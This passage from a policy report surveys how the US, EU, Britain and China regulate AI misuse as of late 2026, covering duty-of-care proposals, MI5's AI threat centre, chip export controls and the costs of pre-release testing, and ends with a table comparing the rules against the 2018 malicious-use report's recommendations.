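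A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it offers much more in return. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That would be stronger than anything in California's law. Writing for Lawfare after the November elections, Smith expected the mixture of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard had become possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

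A duty of care could also settle whether developers should be liable when someone else uses their AI to commit a crime, a question Brundage and colleagues left open. The European Commission proposed special liability rules for AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025. The effect of a duty of care would depend largely on what counts as reasonable care. If courts looked at whether a developer had tested its model and filtered dangerous requests, careful companies would face little risk of liability, but a developer of open-weight models might struggle to show that it had done enough.

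### Britain

Britain has strong public bodies but no general law on frontier AI comparable to the EU's. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the start of 2026. The AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' consent and can't order a company to hand one over or delay a release. Its influence depends on its expertise, which companies evidently value, since they give it access to their best models.

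On 13 October Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre. It is based at MI5 and brings together specialists from several organisations. McCallum said it would "separate the bluster from the realities" (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*). He also said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their attacks.

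The centre could help bring together the scattered evidence on misuse. MI5 can compare a suspect's chatbot history with what the suspect went on to do, which outside researchers can rarely do. It will presumably keep most of its findings secret, so the public may still have to judge AI threats from speeches. The centre has no power to regulate developers.

British law criminalises some misuse of AI. For example, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, including with AI. Police can use such a law against an identified offender whatever model the offender used, which is an advantage over rules for developers.

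### China and international agreements

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Companies that offer it to the public must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if their services could influence public opinion, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. The rules largely govern what a service may publish. They can help against fraud and forged video, but they also serve a government that censors its critics, so they do nothing to reduce the risk, described in the 2018 report, of an authoritarian state misusing AI.

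In November 2026 the Chinese government announced faster work on AI legislation and new safety standards. It isn't yet clear what developers will have to do or what will happen to those who don't comply. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, so the effect on misuse elsewhere will depend largely on whether the standards apply to such models before release.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* is a November report from the World Internet Conference (2026), a body based in Beijing. Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work with Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China, and contributors came from Chinese AI companies and Western universities. They used 22 indicators to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks up to 31 August. Most countries did relatively well at setting up institutions and worse at technical testing, checking compliance and holding people accountable.

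Fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, or for governing open-source AI. The study relies on public information, so it may miss secret arrangements such as the American testing scheme. A country can also score well for a law that it never enforces. The study still suggests that governments find it easier to create an institute than to give it inspection powers.

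Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, may provide an opportunity for wider agreement. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use the presidency to seek global guardrails, and says this will require the United States and China to take part. The proposal mainly aims to prevent people from losing control of powerful AI, but some measures, such as shared tests before release, would also help against misuse.

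A G20 declaration would not bind anyone, since the group can't make law or impose fines. But it might make national rules easier to pass if each government knew its rivals were adopting similar ones.

### Tracking chips and computing power

None of the rules above creates the public database of computing power that Brundage and colleagues imagined. The AI Act comes closest, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or of knowing that it will. The Commission learns about very large training projects this way, but not who owns the rest of the world's AI chips.

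The United States once planned to go further. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make companies report large computing clusters and their locations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Export controls give the government some of the same information. When a company applies for a licence to sell advanced chips abroad, it has to tell the Commerce Department who the buyer is and what the chips are for. The applications are a partial record of who is building data centres in the countries the controls cover. But smugglers don't apply for licences, and a foreign group can rent chips in a country where the owner didn't need a licence.

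In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, which would have extended chip licensing to much of the world. According to Just Security, the department said the rule would have stifled innovation. The rule would have let officials see far more of the chip market. Losing that information is a real setback for detecting dangerous projects, but matters less for stopping ordinary criminals, who can commit fraud with a rented model and a laptop.

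The order against Anthropic used export controls differently, to restrict a finished model. The order could work because Anthropic kept the model on computers it controlled. American export controls generally don't apply to information that is already public, and officials can't recall published weights. The government therefore has more power over a company that limits access to its models than over one that publishes them, which slightly discourages the more cautious choice.

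### Does regulation cost too much?

The main argument against compulsory rules is that they would slow American companies while China catches up. An early draft of the June order let the government examine models for up to 90 days. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. The law firm King & Spalding, citing Politico, says David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had urged him to reconsider. The version he signed allowed 30 days.

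A delay in release matters if the lead is short, and the AI Security Institute estimates a lead of only four to seven months in hacking. If an American company delayed a release by 30 days and its rivals did not, it would lose between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. With a 90-day delay, it would lose between three-sevenths and three-quarters.

This calculation overstates the burden of testing. Customers wait longer, but the company can keep improving the model and using it internally while officials examine it, and officials can run their tests alongside the company's own. The thresholds also exempt most small companies from the strictest rules.

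The lack of published rules also does harm. Companies that had built products on Fable 5 could not have known what would trigger an order like the one in June or how long it would last. Anthropic afterwards called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic would benefit from such regulation, since its competitors would have to pay for precautions it already takes, but that doesn't make its complaint about uncertainty wrong. Foreign governments that lost access also have a reason to look for other suppliers, which does not help America's lead.

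Brundage and colleagues asked policymakers not to impede research unless the benefits were proportionate. By that standard, a short test with published criteria seems easier to justify than an open-ended ban based on secret criteria. It's much less clear whether the EU's longer list of duties is proportionate, since the Commission has been able to enforce it for only four months.

### Requests and rules compared

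Privacy law has changed least. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Brundage and colleagues thought was hard to apply to machine learning, still requires companies to build data protection into their products but lets them choose how. None of the newer AI rules requires differential privacy or secure multi-party computation. The table compares the report's ideas for governments with the rules as of December 2026. It includes evaluation because governments have taken it up, although Brundage and colleagues mainly expected developers to do it.

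| Subject | What governments have done | Is it binding? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration with researchers | EU Scientific Panel, CAISI, AI Security Institute, MI5's new centre | The EU panel has a legal role, but elsewhere developers cooperate by choice | American testing rules are secret, so outside researchers can't check them |
| Evaluation | EU testing duties, American and British tests before release | Only in the EU | The American order's test covers hacking but not biology, and the EU unit is small |
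| Monitoring of computing resources | EU notices of large training projects, American licences for chip exports | Yes | Nobody keeps a public record of who owns the chips |
| Whistleblowing | EU reporting channel and directive, California's protection for safety staff | Yes | Little protection for talking to outside safety groups |
| Privacy | EU data protection law | Yes | No duty to use the techniques that the report discussed |
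| Legislation on misuse | EU labels for chatbots and deepfakes, British law on intimate images, existing American laws on hacking and fraud | Yes | Offenders are hard to identify, and developers' liability is unsettled |
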